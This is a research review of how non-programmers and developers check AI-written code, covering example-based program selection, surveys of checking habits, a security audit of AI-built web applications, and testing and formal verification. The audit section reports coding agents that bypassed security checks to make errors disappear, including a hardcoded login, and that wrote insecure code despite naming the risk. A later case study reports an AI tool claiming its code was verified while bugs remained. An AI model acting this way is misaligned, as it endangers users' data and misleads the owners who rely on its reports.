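The study is good evidence that a warning and a bonus are not enough to make non-programmers find an AI's mistakes reliably. It is weaker evidence of how well they can judge a program by using it, because participants could not enter a different price and see what happened. Several asked for something more concrete than statistics. One chief marketing officer, looking at an analysis without charts or data, complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". The study also had no comparison group of data scientists, so it is unclear how many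 of the flaws an expert would have caught.

### Choosing an example on which programs disagree

The most encouraging result comes from a method that spares people the search for flaws. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, built a system called APEL that asks a person for the right output in a small example and uses the answer to choose between programs. It works in four steps:

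1. An AI model writes many candidate programs for one request. APEL groups those that behave alike and gives each group a starting weight, based on how often the model produced it.
2. APEL searches for a small input on which the likeliest candidates produce different outputs.
3. A person sees the request, the input and the different outputs, and picks the right one. "None of the above" is also an option.
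4. APEL raises the weight of the candidates that produced the chosen output and lowers the others. It then asks about another input unless one candidate is already well ahead.

Suppose a teacher wants a list of students who are "20 or older" and has two candidate programs. The wrong program, which selects only students older than 20, is rated likelier, with a starting weight of 0.6. The correct program, which selects students who are 20 or older, has a starting weight of 0.4.

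APEL would look for a table that includes a student aged exactly 20, because only one of the two programs would list that student. The teacher would then pick the list with the student on it. A table containing only a 19-year-old and a 23-year-old would not distinguish the programs, because both would list just the 23-year-old.

People make mistakes, so APEL does not simply discard the program that gave the other answer. If people pick the wrong output 10% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the "20 or older" program a new weight of:

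0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.86

A second, independent answer in favor of the correct program would raise its weight to about 0.98. If the teacher had picked the wrong list the first time, the weight would have fallen from 0.4 to about 0.07. Asking the same teacher again helps little if the mistake came from a misunderstanding, because the teacher would probably repeat it.

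The teacher does not need to know that the programs differ by a single symbol, `>` in one and `>=` in the other. The same approach can reveal errors that are hard to see even for someone who reads code. One request in the study was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty program listed the first names of dog owners and cat owners separately, then returned the names on both lists. On a table where Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, it wrongly returns "Alice". Anyone looking at the table can see that neither Alice has both pets.

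### How well the non-programmers did

Zhong, Snell and colleagues tested APEL on 240 requests from Spider, which pairs questions about databases with SQL programs written by database experts. OpenAI's Codex generated the candidate programs. The 11 participants were university students who were not studying computer science and had never used SQL. After a 12-minute video tutorial, they answered up to three questions per request. The tables they saw averaged about eight records.

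| Difficulty of request | Codex's likeliest program was right | Program chosen with APEL was right | Experts' original program was right | A right program was among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

Participants raised the share of correct programs from 59% to 75%, the same as the experts' share. APEL reached this result even though only 72% of the participants' individual answers were right, because it combined answers from two or three people, on average, with the starting weights from Codex.

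The tie with the experts is less impressive than it sounds. To decide which programs were right, two of the researchers answered APEL's questions and then corrected 61 of the 240 original programs. The experts' 75% is the share that the researchers left unchanged. Using APEL to write the answer key may have favored programs chosen with APEL. The researchers tried to limit this bias by keeping the original program whenever a request was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. The experts also had no AI-written candidates to choose from. The comparison with Codex is fairer, because both figures come from the same set of candidates.

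The experts' mistakes often involved edge cases that a non-programmer can understand. One program, meant to find the youngest person, returned a single name even if two people shared the lowest age. Another was supposed to list every singer and how many concerts each had given, but it left out singers who had given none. Someone shown a table of three singers, one of them without a concert, can notice that a name is missing from the output without understanding SQL.

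The inputs had to be small enough for a person to work out the right output. In a simulation on a larger set of requests, the researchers replaced the participants with a computer that always picked the right output. APEL then chose the right program 91% of the time. With Spider's own sample databases and one question per request, it was right 86% of the time, but those databases had an average of 33,295 records, far too many for a person to work through. APEL's tables had about ten records per request in total.

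### When asking about examples works

APEL needs at least one correct candidate. In the study, 12% of the requests had none, so no answers could have led APEL to the right program for them. A mistake that all the candidates share also tends to stay hidden, because APEL looks for inputs on which they disagree. For example, if every candidate for a leap-year function ignored the century rule, nothing would lead APEL to ask about 1900, though the search could find that year if even one candidate included the rule.

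The person must also know the right output. Some requests were too vague to determine it, such as one to count Kyle's friends when the table contained two students named Kyle. Others required tiring arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456. In such cases a person may guess, which can lead APEL toward the wrong program.

APEL compares programs only by their output, so it cannot show whether a program is secure or easy to maintain. It also needs a fast way to find small inputs on which the candidate programs give different outputs, which is harder for a whole application than for a database query. Zhong, Snell and colleagues tested it with people only on SQL, and their test on patterns for searching text used simulated answers.

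These conditions help explain why the students did better than the marketing professionals. A question such as "which students are 20 or older?" has one right answer for a given table, and APEL's users only had to recognize it. The marketing staff had to decide what might be wrong with an analysis of an open question, such as why sales suddenly peaked. The two studies suggest that inexperienced users should check small cases for which they already know the answer. They do not prove that asking about examples works better, because they used different people, tasks and measures.

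A user can do this by hand. A teacher could test the "Debtors" screen of the school-trips app with two imaginary pupils, one who has paid and one who has not. The screen would show both names, which is obviously wrong. But the teacher would have to think to include a pupil who has paid, whereas APEL could find such a case automatically if another candidate program handled it correctly.

### Showing the values inside a running program

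Another way to make errors visible is to show the values a program calculates between its input and final output. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built a Python editor that displays these values beside each line and updates them whenever the code changes. They tested it with 15 students and two professional engineers, all of whom could program. Eight had the live display, and the other nine could run the code and print values themselves.

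One task was to write a program that found the most common pair of neighboring letters in a text and, in a tie, returned the pair that came first alphabetically. Participants received five AI-written suggestions, all wrong. Three people without the live display submitted a program that handled ties incorrectly. One of them had never run it, and the other two had tried only one suggestion on the text provided. One of those two believed, because of an incorrect comment in the code, that the program settled ties alphabetically.

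Five of the eight people with the display found the problem from the values inside the program, where they could see that several pairs of letters had the same count. The final output was a single pair, and it was hard to tell from the text whether another pair was just as common.

In the other task, calculating statistics about dogs, three people without the display ran out of time before working out which suggestions were right. Everyone with the display judged the suggestions correctly on both tasks. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.206 for each task). The six failures came from five of the nine people without the display, one of whom failed both tasks. Comparing this with no failures among the eight people with the display gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, but a comparison chosen after seeing the results is weak evidence.

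It is uncertain whether a live display would help people who cannot program. Spreadsheets have always shown the result of every formula, and most still contain errors. A value inside a program is useful only to someone who knows what it should be. A non-programmer could probably understand that two letter pairs have equal counts, but would first have to find those counts among the other values on the screen.

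## Surveys of users and audits of deployed applications

In ordinary work, people decide for themselves how much checking is enough, whereas in an experiment the researchers decide what people check and how long they have. Researchers have studied checking in ordinary work by asking users what they do and by looking for flaws in the applications that people put online.

### How scientists check AI-written code

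Scientists who write their own code often have a weak oracle, because they do not know the right answer in advance. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzes 506 accounts written in July and August 2025 by researchers, mostly at U.S. universities. Each account described one task for which the researcher had used an AI tool and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable.

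| Check | Share of accounts that mention it |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relying on subject knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Asking another person | 2.0% |
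| Calculating by hand | 1.2% |
| Asking a different AI | 0.4% |

These figures are minimums, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people wrote. For example, someone who mentioned looking at a plot must have run the code that drew it, but the researchers recorded only that the person looked at the plot. The figure for automated tests may also be too low, since 28.7% of respondents said they regularly use unit tests, which check small parts of a program.

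How much a run reveals depends on the task. Someone who asks for thicker lines on a graph can see whether they are thicker, but the result of merging two tables can look normal even when rows are missing. One respondent dealt with this by making two small data files with an obvious right answer. In 31 of 88 accounts of debugging, running the code was the only check. An error message can disappear because the AI fixed the cause or because it changed something it should have left alone.

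Some respondents insisted that they never copied code mindlessly. Another wrote that "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it", and said they increasingly just ran the code to see what happened. This is one person's habit, but it is risky because complicated code leaves more room for mistakes that running it does not reveal.

O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between people's confidence in their checking and the checks they reported. People were more confident if they trusted the tool more or felt more able to do the task alone. They described their checks in short written accounts, which are a crude measure and may have hidden a real link. Even so, a scientist's confidence in AI-written code seems to be a poor guide to how thoroughly they checked it.

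Most of these respondents used chatbots, so people who use coding agents may check differently.

### Vibe coders' testing habits

Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 vibe coders in February 2026, of whom 54 were professional developers, 54 were novices and 54 had no programming training. In all three groups, the typical respondent agreed that they usually run the code once to see if it works. The typical respondent also agreed that they carefully test or review AI-written code before using it. Some people may regard a single run as careful testing, or describe themselves as more careful than they are.

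The groups differed more in how often they checked AI-written code. About 45% of the professionals said they always check it before use, and the only respondents who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to respond to an error by asking the AI to try again, and to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code.

All three groups were about equally aware that AI-written code can look right and behave wrongly, but the non-developers had fewer ways to act on that awareness. Practice may matter more than job title. People who spent more time coding without AI checked more often, and the differences between the groups were no longer significant once Fawzy and colleagues controlled for such habits.

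*Vibe Coding in Practice*, the same team's earlier review, cannot show how common it is to skip testing, because the team excluded accounts by experienced developers who had checked their code carefully.

Coding agents also write tests. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of the changes that agents committed to software projects added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other changes. But agents had not touched any tests in 40% of the projects where they had worked. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which tests were included in 42.9% of proposed changes made with an agent's help and 40.0% of those made without it. These figures do not measure the quality of the tests.

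### An audit of 200 live applications

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined applications that people had already published. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for traces of two AI tools, Claude Code and Lovable (a platform that builds web applications from descriptions). They found 74,800 projects and kept 38,078 after removing tutorials, projects with little documentation, and very small or very large ones.

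Deng and colleagues then kept a project only if an AI had made the first saved version and had contributed at least 90% of both the saved changes and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, about 96% of them web applications. Of the web applications, 984 had a working public link, and they chose 200 of those at random.

Two coding agents, one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other GPT-5.3-Codex, each audited every application twice with different security instructions. The researchers then narrowed down the results:

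| Stage | Reported flaws left |
|---|---|
| Four AI audits of each application | 11,150 |
| Merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced | 2,125 |
| Having an AI agent trace each flaw in the code and try a harmless attack on the live site | 1,287 |
| Keeping only flaws that two researchers both judged exploitable | 1,186 |

Without this filtering, a count of reported flaws is a poor measure of real ones. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in another article titled *Vibe Coding in Practice*, ran one automated scanner on seven of their own prototypes, and it reported 970 security issues. Deng and colleagues merged or discarded almost nine in ten of their raw reports, so the seven prototypes could have far fewer than 970 real flaws.

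The audit found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91.0% (95% confidence interval about 86% to 94%). An application with one minor flaw counts the same in that share as one with a dozen critical flaws. The affected applications had a median of six vulnerabilities, and the researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities as critical or high in severity.

The auditors could also have missed flaws. Two security researchers who had not seen the reports examined 20 of the applications and found nothing new. Deng and colleagues used the rule of three (3/20) to estimate a miss rate below 15%. Strictly, this is a limit on the share of applications in which such reviewers would find something new, and it excludes flaws that both people and AI overlook. The AI audits found 95.70% of the known vulnerabilities in a practice application.

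### Why owners do not see broken access control

The most common problem was broken access control, which lets people see or change things they have no right to. It affected 64.0% of the applications.

Suppose parents can log in to a school-trips app to see their own child's payments. When a parent opens the page, the browser requests record 41 from the server. The server should check that the record belongs to that parent's child. If the server does not check this, the parent can request record 42 and see another family's payments.

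An owner who clicks through the app would notice nothing wrong, because its screens link each parent only to the right record. To find the flaw, someone has to send a request that the screens don't offer, which an attacker can do without using the screens. About 77% of the access control flaws in the audit were in server code, which users do not see.

Some of the other flaws would have been easier to find. In one application, the login code contained a note to add password verification later, but nobody did, so anyone who entered a registered email address could log in. An owner who always typed the right password would have seen the login work, but one attempt with a wrong password would have exposed the problem.

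Judging an application by using it can lead to new flaws. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities to changes in which the agent fixed a visible problem by weakening or bypassing a security check. In one case, the agent responded to a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code, and the owner would have seen only that the login now worked.

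The largest group, 55.5% of the vulnerabilities, broke security rules that the user's request had not mentioned. To test whether different instructions would help, Deng and colleagues repeated the original task for 70 of the vulnerabilities, three times under each of eight conditions. With a short request in a non-expert's words, an agent using GPT-5.6 Terra reproduced the flaw in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11.0%. Asking the agent to review its own changes (23.8%) or using a stronger model (26.2%) made little difference.

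A detailed technical request raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed it more literally. Across all eight conditions, the agent explicitly identified the risk but still wrote the insecure code in about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a flaw.

### No human-written applications for comparison

Deng and colleagues did not audit any human-written applications, so their results cannot show that AI-written ones are less secure. They do cite data from OWASP, an organization that ranks common security risks in web applications, in which broken access control affected 3.74% of applications, compared with 64.0% in the audit. But they warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the data differ in scope and in how people looked for flaws.

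A fair comparison would apply the same four AI audits and the same human review to human-written applications of similar size, purpose and age. Controlled experiments with developers, which do have comparison groups, have not established that AI assistants make code less secure.

The same gap limits what the audit shows about causes. Deng and colleagues could trace how a flaw entered an application, for example because nobody had stated a security rule, but they could not tell whether a human programmer given the same request would have made the same mistake.

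The audit is much better evidence of how common vulnerabilities are in deployed open-source web applications that Claude Code or Lovable wrote almost entirely. The rate could be different in private business software or in applications written with more human involvement. Some of the audited applications may be demonstrations with few users, but others clearly matter, such as a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large amount of customer information.

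### The Lovable database exposure

On March 20, 2025, Matt Palmer examined Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how he altered one of the site's requests and received the email addresses of about 500 users.

Applications built with Lovable often let a visitor's browser connect directly to the database. The browser's key is public by design, so protecting the data depends on row-level security, rules that set which records each person may read or change. One of them, Linkable, lacked such rules for its table of users. It could still work normally because its own pages requested only the records they needed.

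Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script to look for the same flaw in 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. It found 303 exposed points of access in 170 projects, 10.3% of those checked. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other services. According to Palmer, another engineer independently found the flaw in April and extracted people's home addresses and information about their debts.

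Later that month, Lovable introduced a security scanner. Palmer reports that it checked only whether a project had any row-level rule, not whether the rule was correct. A project could therefore pass the scan and still be open to unauthorized access. In May, Palmer added a record to Linkable and marked it as paid without paying.

Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, and so had an interest in the story. But the flaw is also listed in the U.S. government's vulnerability database, where NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) describes it as letting outsiders read or write to the databases of generated sites. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists a critical severity score of 9.3. The NIST entry also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. However, many of those customers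 could not have checked the rules themselves.

Palmer's 10.3% is far below the 64.0% of applications with broken access control in the later audit, but the script looked for one kind of flaw, visited only home pages and did not log in, while Deng and colleagues read the code. As with benchmarks, a more thorough search finds more flaws. Incidents like this one show how a flaw can harm users, but not how often this happens, because people rarely write about applications that leaked nothing.

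### Programs that worked until people asked more of them

Other accounts describe programs that looked finished but did not work correctly. Waseem and colleagues built a code-analysis tool whose dashboard, analysis view and editing screen each worked well alone. When the analysis results did not display correctly, they asked the AI to fix the problem. Each attempt added hundreds of lines without fixing the main fault. They eventually read the code and found the cause, a mismatch between the server code and the browser code.

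Code still needs testing even when an AI tool says it has checked it. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database Software Application* (2026) describes a project in which a non-developer did about 80% of the work and a developer did the rest. At each step, the tool reported that its code was verified, but the two kept finding errors, some of them basic. The paper calls the final application bug-free, but their testing could not establish that.

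Anthropic's work on compilers, which translate code into a runnable form, used much larger test suites. Claude Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed these suites, but Anthropic reports that the compiler still could not compile some software. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a more successful attempt with Opus 4.6. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the core of the Linux operating system.

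The new compiler also compiles SQLite, Postgres and Redis, three widely used database programs. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini could not fix all of the compiler's limitations, which include missing support for 16-bit code. Building Linux tests a compiler far more than a collection of short examples does, because Linux combines so many features of the language, though other programs may combine them differently.

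## Evidence beyond running the code

After a program passes its tests, a developer can still assess how good the tests were, try many more inputs, have a tool or an AI model read the code, or have a computer prove that the code meets a specification. Each of these checks can reveal errors that the tests missed, but each compares the program with something else, such as a list of known mistakes or a written rule, and misses any error that the two share.

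### Measuring the tests

Code coverage is the share of a program that its tests execute. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) compared three versions of it. Statement coverage counts instructions, and decision coverage counts the branches from each decision. Modified condition coverage requires every combination of true and false among a decision's conditions, so a decision with *n* conditions needs 2^*n* tests.

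The leap-year function that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 reaches 100% on all three coverage measures with two tests, 2023 and 2024. Either test runs the function's only line, and together they make its only condition both false and true. Coverage can identify existing code that no test has run, but it can't reveal that the rule for century years is missing.

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would notice a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. These altered copies are called mutants, and a mutant that passes all the tests has survived. Here are five mutants of `year % 4 == 0`, with the function's original tests on 2023, 2024 and 2000:

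| Mutant | Caught? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `year % 4 != 0` | Yes | It returns "true" for 2023. |
| `year % 5 == 0` | Yes | It returns "false" for 2024. |
| `year % 2 == 0` | No | A test on 2022 would catch it. |
| `year % 8 == 0` | No | A test on 2028 would catch it. |
| `year % 4 <= 0` | No | No test can catch it, because the remainder is never below zero. |

The last one is an equivalent mutant, which always gives the same answers as the original. No algorithm can recognize every equivalent mutant, so people have to inspect the mutants that survive the tests.

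Adding tests for 2022 and 2028 will catch every mutant in the table except the equivalent one, but the suite will still miss the century error. Mutation testing is more useful when the code is right and the tests are weak. If the function contained the full rule and had the same three tests, a mutant without the century part would be identical to the divide-by-4 function. It would pass all three tests, which would lead the tester to try 1900.

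### Does coverage predict bug finding?

Larger test suites usually cover more code and catch more bugs, so coverage and bug finding may be correlated only because both increase with suite size. To separate the effect of coverage from that of size, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests each from the test collections of five large Java programs. They used mutants as stand-ins for bugs.

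When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of test suites, suites with higher coverage caught many more mutants, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 (1 would mean that both measures rank the suites identically). Among suites of equal size, the correlations were usually low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date library, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Stricter kinds of coverage were hardly better predictors than the simplest kind. They conclude that high coverage does not show that a suite is good, though low coverage can reveal a poor one.

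Holmes later co-wrote a paper that criticizes this method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). It points out that developers write tests to cover something, and the suite grows as a result; they do not pick a fixed number of tests at random. Because coverage and size rise together, holding size constant necessarily weakens the link between coverage and bug finding.

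Chen and colleagues instead built test suites for 231 real bugs, adding a test only if it covered new code or, in a second version, caught a new mutant. Both methods found more bugs than the same number of randomly chosen tests. Coverage was at least as good a guide as mutants until the tests had covered everything they could, and switching to mutants at that point worked best. The two papers are compatible because coverage can help a developer choose the next test even though a high final score is weak evidence that the suite will catch bugs.

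A non-programmer can ask a coding agent for a coverage figure, but can't easily judge a surviving mutant by reading it. The agent could turn the mutant into a question such as "Is 2022 a leap year?", which the person can answer without knowing how to program.

### Generating more tests

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that every output of the program must obey, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to look for a violation. The tester doesn't have to supply the right answer for each input.

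The average calendar year has 365.2425 days, so any 400 consecutive years contain 0.2425 × 400 = 97 leap years. A tool can pick a random starting year, run the leap-year function on the next 400 years and count how many times it returns true. The divide-by-4 function returns true 100 times, so it fails from any starting year, and the tester does not need to know which three years are wrong.

The choice of property matters more than the number of inputs. The leap-year pattern also repeats every 400 years, and two consecutive years are never both leap years, but the faulty function satisfies both properties for every year. Even requiring 97 leap years in each 400-year cycle is not a complete specification, because a function that treated the first 97 years of each cycle as leap years would pass.

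Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or deliberately damaged inputs and usually checks only for crashes and freezes. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and vary it to make more inputs. Fuzzing suits programs that read files or messages from untrusted sources, but it would miss the error in the divide-by-4 function, which never crashes.

Fuzzers find more bugs when developers make silent errors visible. AddressSanitizer, for example, stops a program when it reads or writes outside its reserved memory. Blain and Noiseux used it to confirm four memory flaws in AI-written C code, though their inputs came from a mathematical solver, not a fuzzer.

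Other tools generate whole sequences of actions. Chen and colleagues describe two for Java. Randoop extends sequences that have already run successfully, and EvoSuite alters and combines tests to cover more code. Neither has information about what the program's owner wanted, so both can miss a wrong answer that doesn't cause a crash.

People who cannot program can still state properties. The teacher with the school-trips app could say that no pupil who has paid should appear on the "Debtors" screen, and ask an agent to test this with many made-up pupils. She would have to trust the agent to turn her sentence into the right test.

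### Static analysis

Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, mainly find recognizable kinds of mistakes. They search for dangerous patterns, and some also trace where data can go, such as from a web form into a database command. Neither method would flag the divide-by-4 function, because it is an ordinary line of code.

Some mistakes are hard to recognize because they depend on arithmetic. Suppose a C program reserves memory for *n* numbers of 4 bytes each, on a computer that stores sizes in 32 bits. If *n* is 2^30 + 1, the program needs 2^32 + 4 bytes. That size doesn't fit in 32 bits and wraps around to 4, so the program reserves room for one number and then tries to store over a billion. A solver can find this value of *n*. Most of the flaws that existing tools missed in Blain and Noiseux's comparison were of this kind.

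Static tools also raise false alarms. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes an evaluation in which 525 of 1,974 warnings, or 27%, were false. It also describes a study in which an AI model removed over 85% of the false alarms in a manually checked sample from eight C and C++ projects. A model used this way could also discard genuine warnings.

A non-programmer can start a scan with one click on some platforms, but may not know which warnings matter. A clean result can also mislead, as when Lovable's first scanner passed projects whose databases were open to strangers.

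### Review by a second AI model

An AI reviewer reads code and describes possible faults in ordinary language, so it is the easiest of these checks for a non-programmer to use. It does not depend on the tests, so a reviewer that applies the calendar rules correctly could find the missing century rule even if nobody had tested 1900. It may not help if it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the code.

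*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI reviewers find a known bug. It used 174 past changes to open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. The best reviewers, which used GPT-5.2 or GPT-5-mini and revised their comments before submitting them, found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, found only 8.1%, even though the AI models grading the reviews rated 78% of its comments as useful.

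The two GPT reviewers found nearly half of the high-severity bugs and about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. The best reviewers of late 2026 may do better, because the study used older models that could not run the code. The bugs may also have been harder than average to spot, since all of them had made it into a real project.

Review results depend heavily on the code being reviewed. Researchers often report an F1 score, which is high only if a reviewer finds most of the defects and most of its reports are right. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models and reported an F1 of 0.847 on artificial examples but 0.066 on real changes. Combining several models did not improve the results. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested reviews that continue over several rounds of changes, and the best model scored slightly above 0.55.

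Blain and Noiseux obtained a much higher figure when they showed models their own flawed programs and asked them to identify security problems. The models identified 70 of 89, or 78.7%. But the programs were short, the question was specific, and every program had a flaw, so a model that called all code insecure would have scored 100%.

False alarms are a serious problem with AI reviewers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct programs, and more often when given more elaborate instructions. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 AI agents, some of them assigned to argue against the finding, agreed on a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL that a single test disproved. A non-programmer can test a reviewer's claim by asking for an input that makes the program go wrong, and then trying it.

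### Formal proof

In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program meets a written specification on every allowed input. Developers write programs for verification with tools like Dafny, Verus or Lean. They often have to add instructions that guide the proof but don't affect how the program runs, as *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains.

In Dafny, the specification includes "ensures" clauses, which are promises about the result. For the leap-year function, the promise could be:

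`ensures result == (year % 4 == 0 && (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0))`

Here `&&` means "and", and `||` means "or". The divide-by-4 function would fail this check because it gives the wrong answer for 1900. A function that passes is right for every year, including years that nobody would think to test.

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. If the programmer believes that every fourth year is a leap year and writes `ensures result == (year % 4 == 0)`, the tool will prove that the faulty function meets its specification. A specification can also be correct but incomplete. Every leap year is divisible by 4, but if the specification requires only that the year be divisible by 4 when the result is true, a function that returns "false" for every year also satisfies it.

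Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give a similar example about sorting a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program can satisfy it by always returning an empty list. Closing that loophole takes several more conditions. The table shows what a useless program could return for the list 3, 1, 3 as the specification grows:

| Specification | Output of a useless program that meets it |
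|---|---|
| The output is in order. | An empty list |
| It also has the same length as the input. | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every item in it also comes from the input. | 1, 1, 1 |
| Each item also appears as often as in the input. | None: only 1, 3, 3 is allowed |

The final version fully determines the output. It still doesn't limit how long the program may take.

### Bugs in verified systems

A proof also depends on everything around the verified code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran randomly generated programs through many compilers and compared the results, a form of differential testing. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof for most of its work. They found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. But in its verified middle stages they found none of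 the errors they had found in all the other compilers, even after about six years of processor time.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most arose where verified code met unverified code, such as the code that handles files and network messages. None were found in the verified rules for coordinating the computers. Both studies suggest that proof works very well for the parts of a system it covers, and that the rest still needs ordinary testing.

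### When AI writes the proof

Producing a verified program used to require specialists, but AI models can now attempt the code, the specification and the proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, November 2026) examined what such proofs cover. It reproduced an earlier method with Claude Opus 4.7, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the resulting solutions to HumanEval problems. But 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no "ensures" clause, which states what must be true of a program's answer. For those solutions, Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program always finishes, but not whether its answer was correct.

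Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, which requires every program to have at least one promise that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. This can happen when a program should return the largest number in a list, for example, but its specification accepts any number from zero up. A program that always returns 0 would then meet the specification. Some failures may instead come from errors in the hidden tests.

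On the second set, 687 competition problems, the system produced a complete and correct result in 7.8% of attempts. Earlier published figures, with a single attempt per problem, were 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, but the conditions differed too much for a fair ranking. Newer models may do much better, though a higher success rate at writing proofs would not by itself mean that the specifications were right.

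### Who checks the specification?

Somebody still has to judge whether the specification describes what the owner wanted. The verifier cannot, because it is not given the original request. Amster and colleagues' test set includes 182 pairs in which the Dafny specification does not match the request, and the program passes verification in every case.

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, uses two AI models. One translates the specification into English without seeing the request, so it cannot repeat what the owner asked for. The other compares the translation with the request. In one case the request was to remove the first item from a list, but the translation described a list without its last item, which exposed the mistake. For Dafny, the average of the success rates on faithful and faulty specifications was 93.1% with claimcheck and 84.0% with a single model that saw both texts. When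 they also showed the specification to the comparing model, the benefit nearly disappeared for the strongest model they tried.

Translating code into English may not be enough for people who cannot read code, because rules can be hard to judge in any language. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, 49 of them unfamiliar with formal methods, whether sets of rules guaranteed that a robot would win a simple game of capture the flag. The rules were no longer than a paragraph, according to MIT News. Participants were right 45% of the time. About half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved all of them would have been right about 50% of the time.

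Writing the rules in English did not significantly help, although participants preferred it. Participants tended to approve rules, and when the rules allowed the robot to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Wrongly approving rules is the more dangerous mistake because a bad specification gets accepted.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up with 55 adults, some of whom were asked to draw routes that obeyed the rules before they decided. Accuracy was 66% to 67% in the groups that drew routes and 62% in the group that did not, but the difference was not significant. Guessing would give 50%.

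People may do better when a tool chooses the examples. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) built such a tool, PICK, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. It resembles APEL, which helped non-programmers choose between database programs. PICK shows people examples on which several candidate rules disagree, and they accept or reject each example. The first experiment used regular expressions (text patterns), with 50 people in each group.

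| Task | Right when choosing from a list of patterns | Right with examples and the list | Right with examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of *a* and *b* | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

None of the date patterns was correct, so the right response was to reject them all. Most people who judged examples rejected them all, while most who only read the patterns did not. The gains for variable names were too small to rule out chance. PICK also improved accuracy on access-control policies, the rules for who may see or change what.

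All of PICK's participants had some programming experience. APEL's participants had never used the database language they were judging, but each request covered only one small query. None of these experiments asked laypeople to judge the specification of a whole application, where they would also have to notice rules that nobody had thought to write down.
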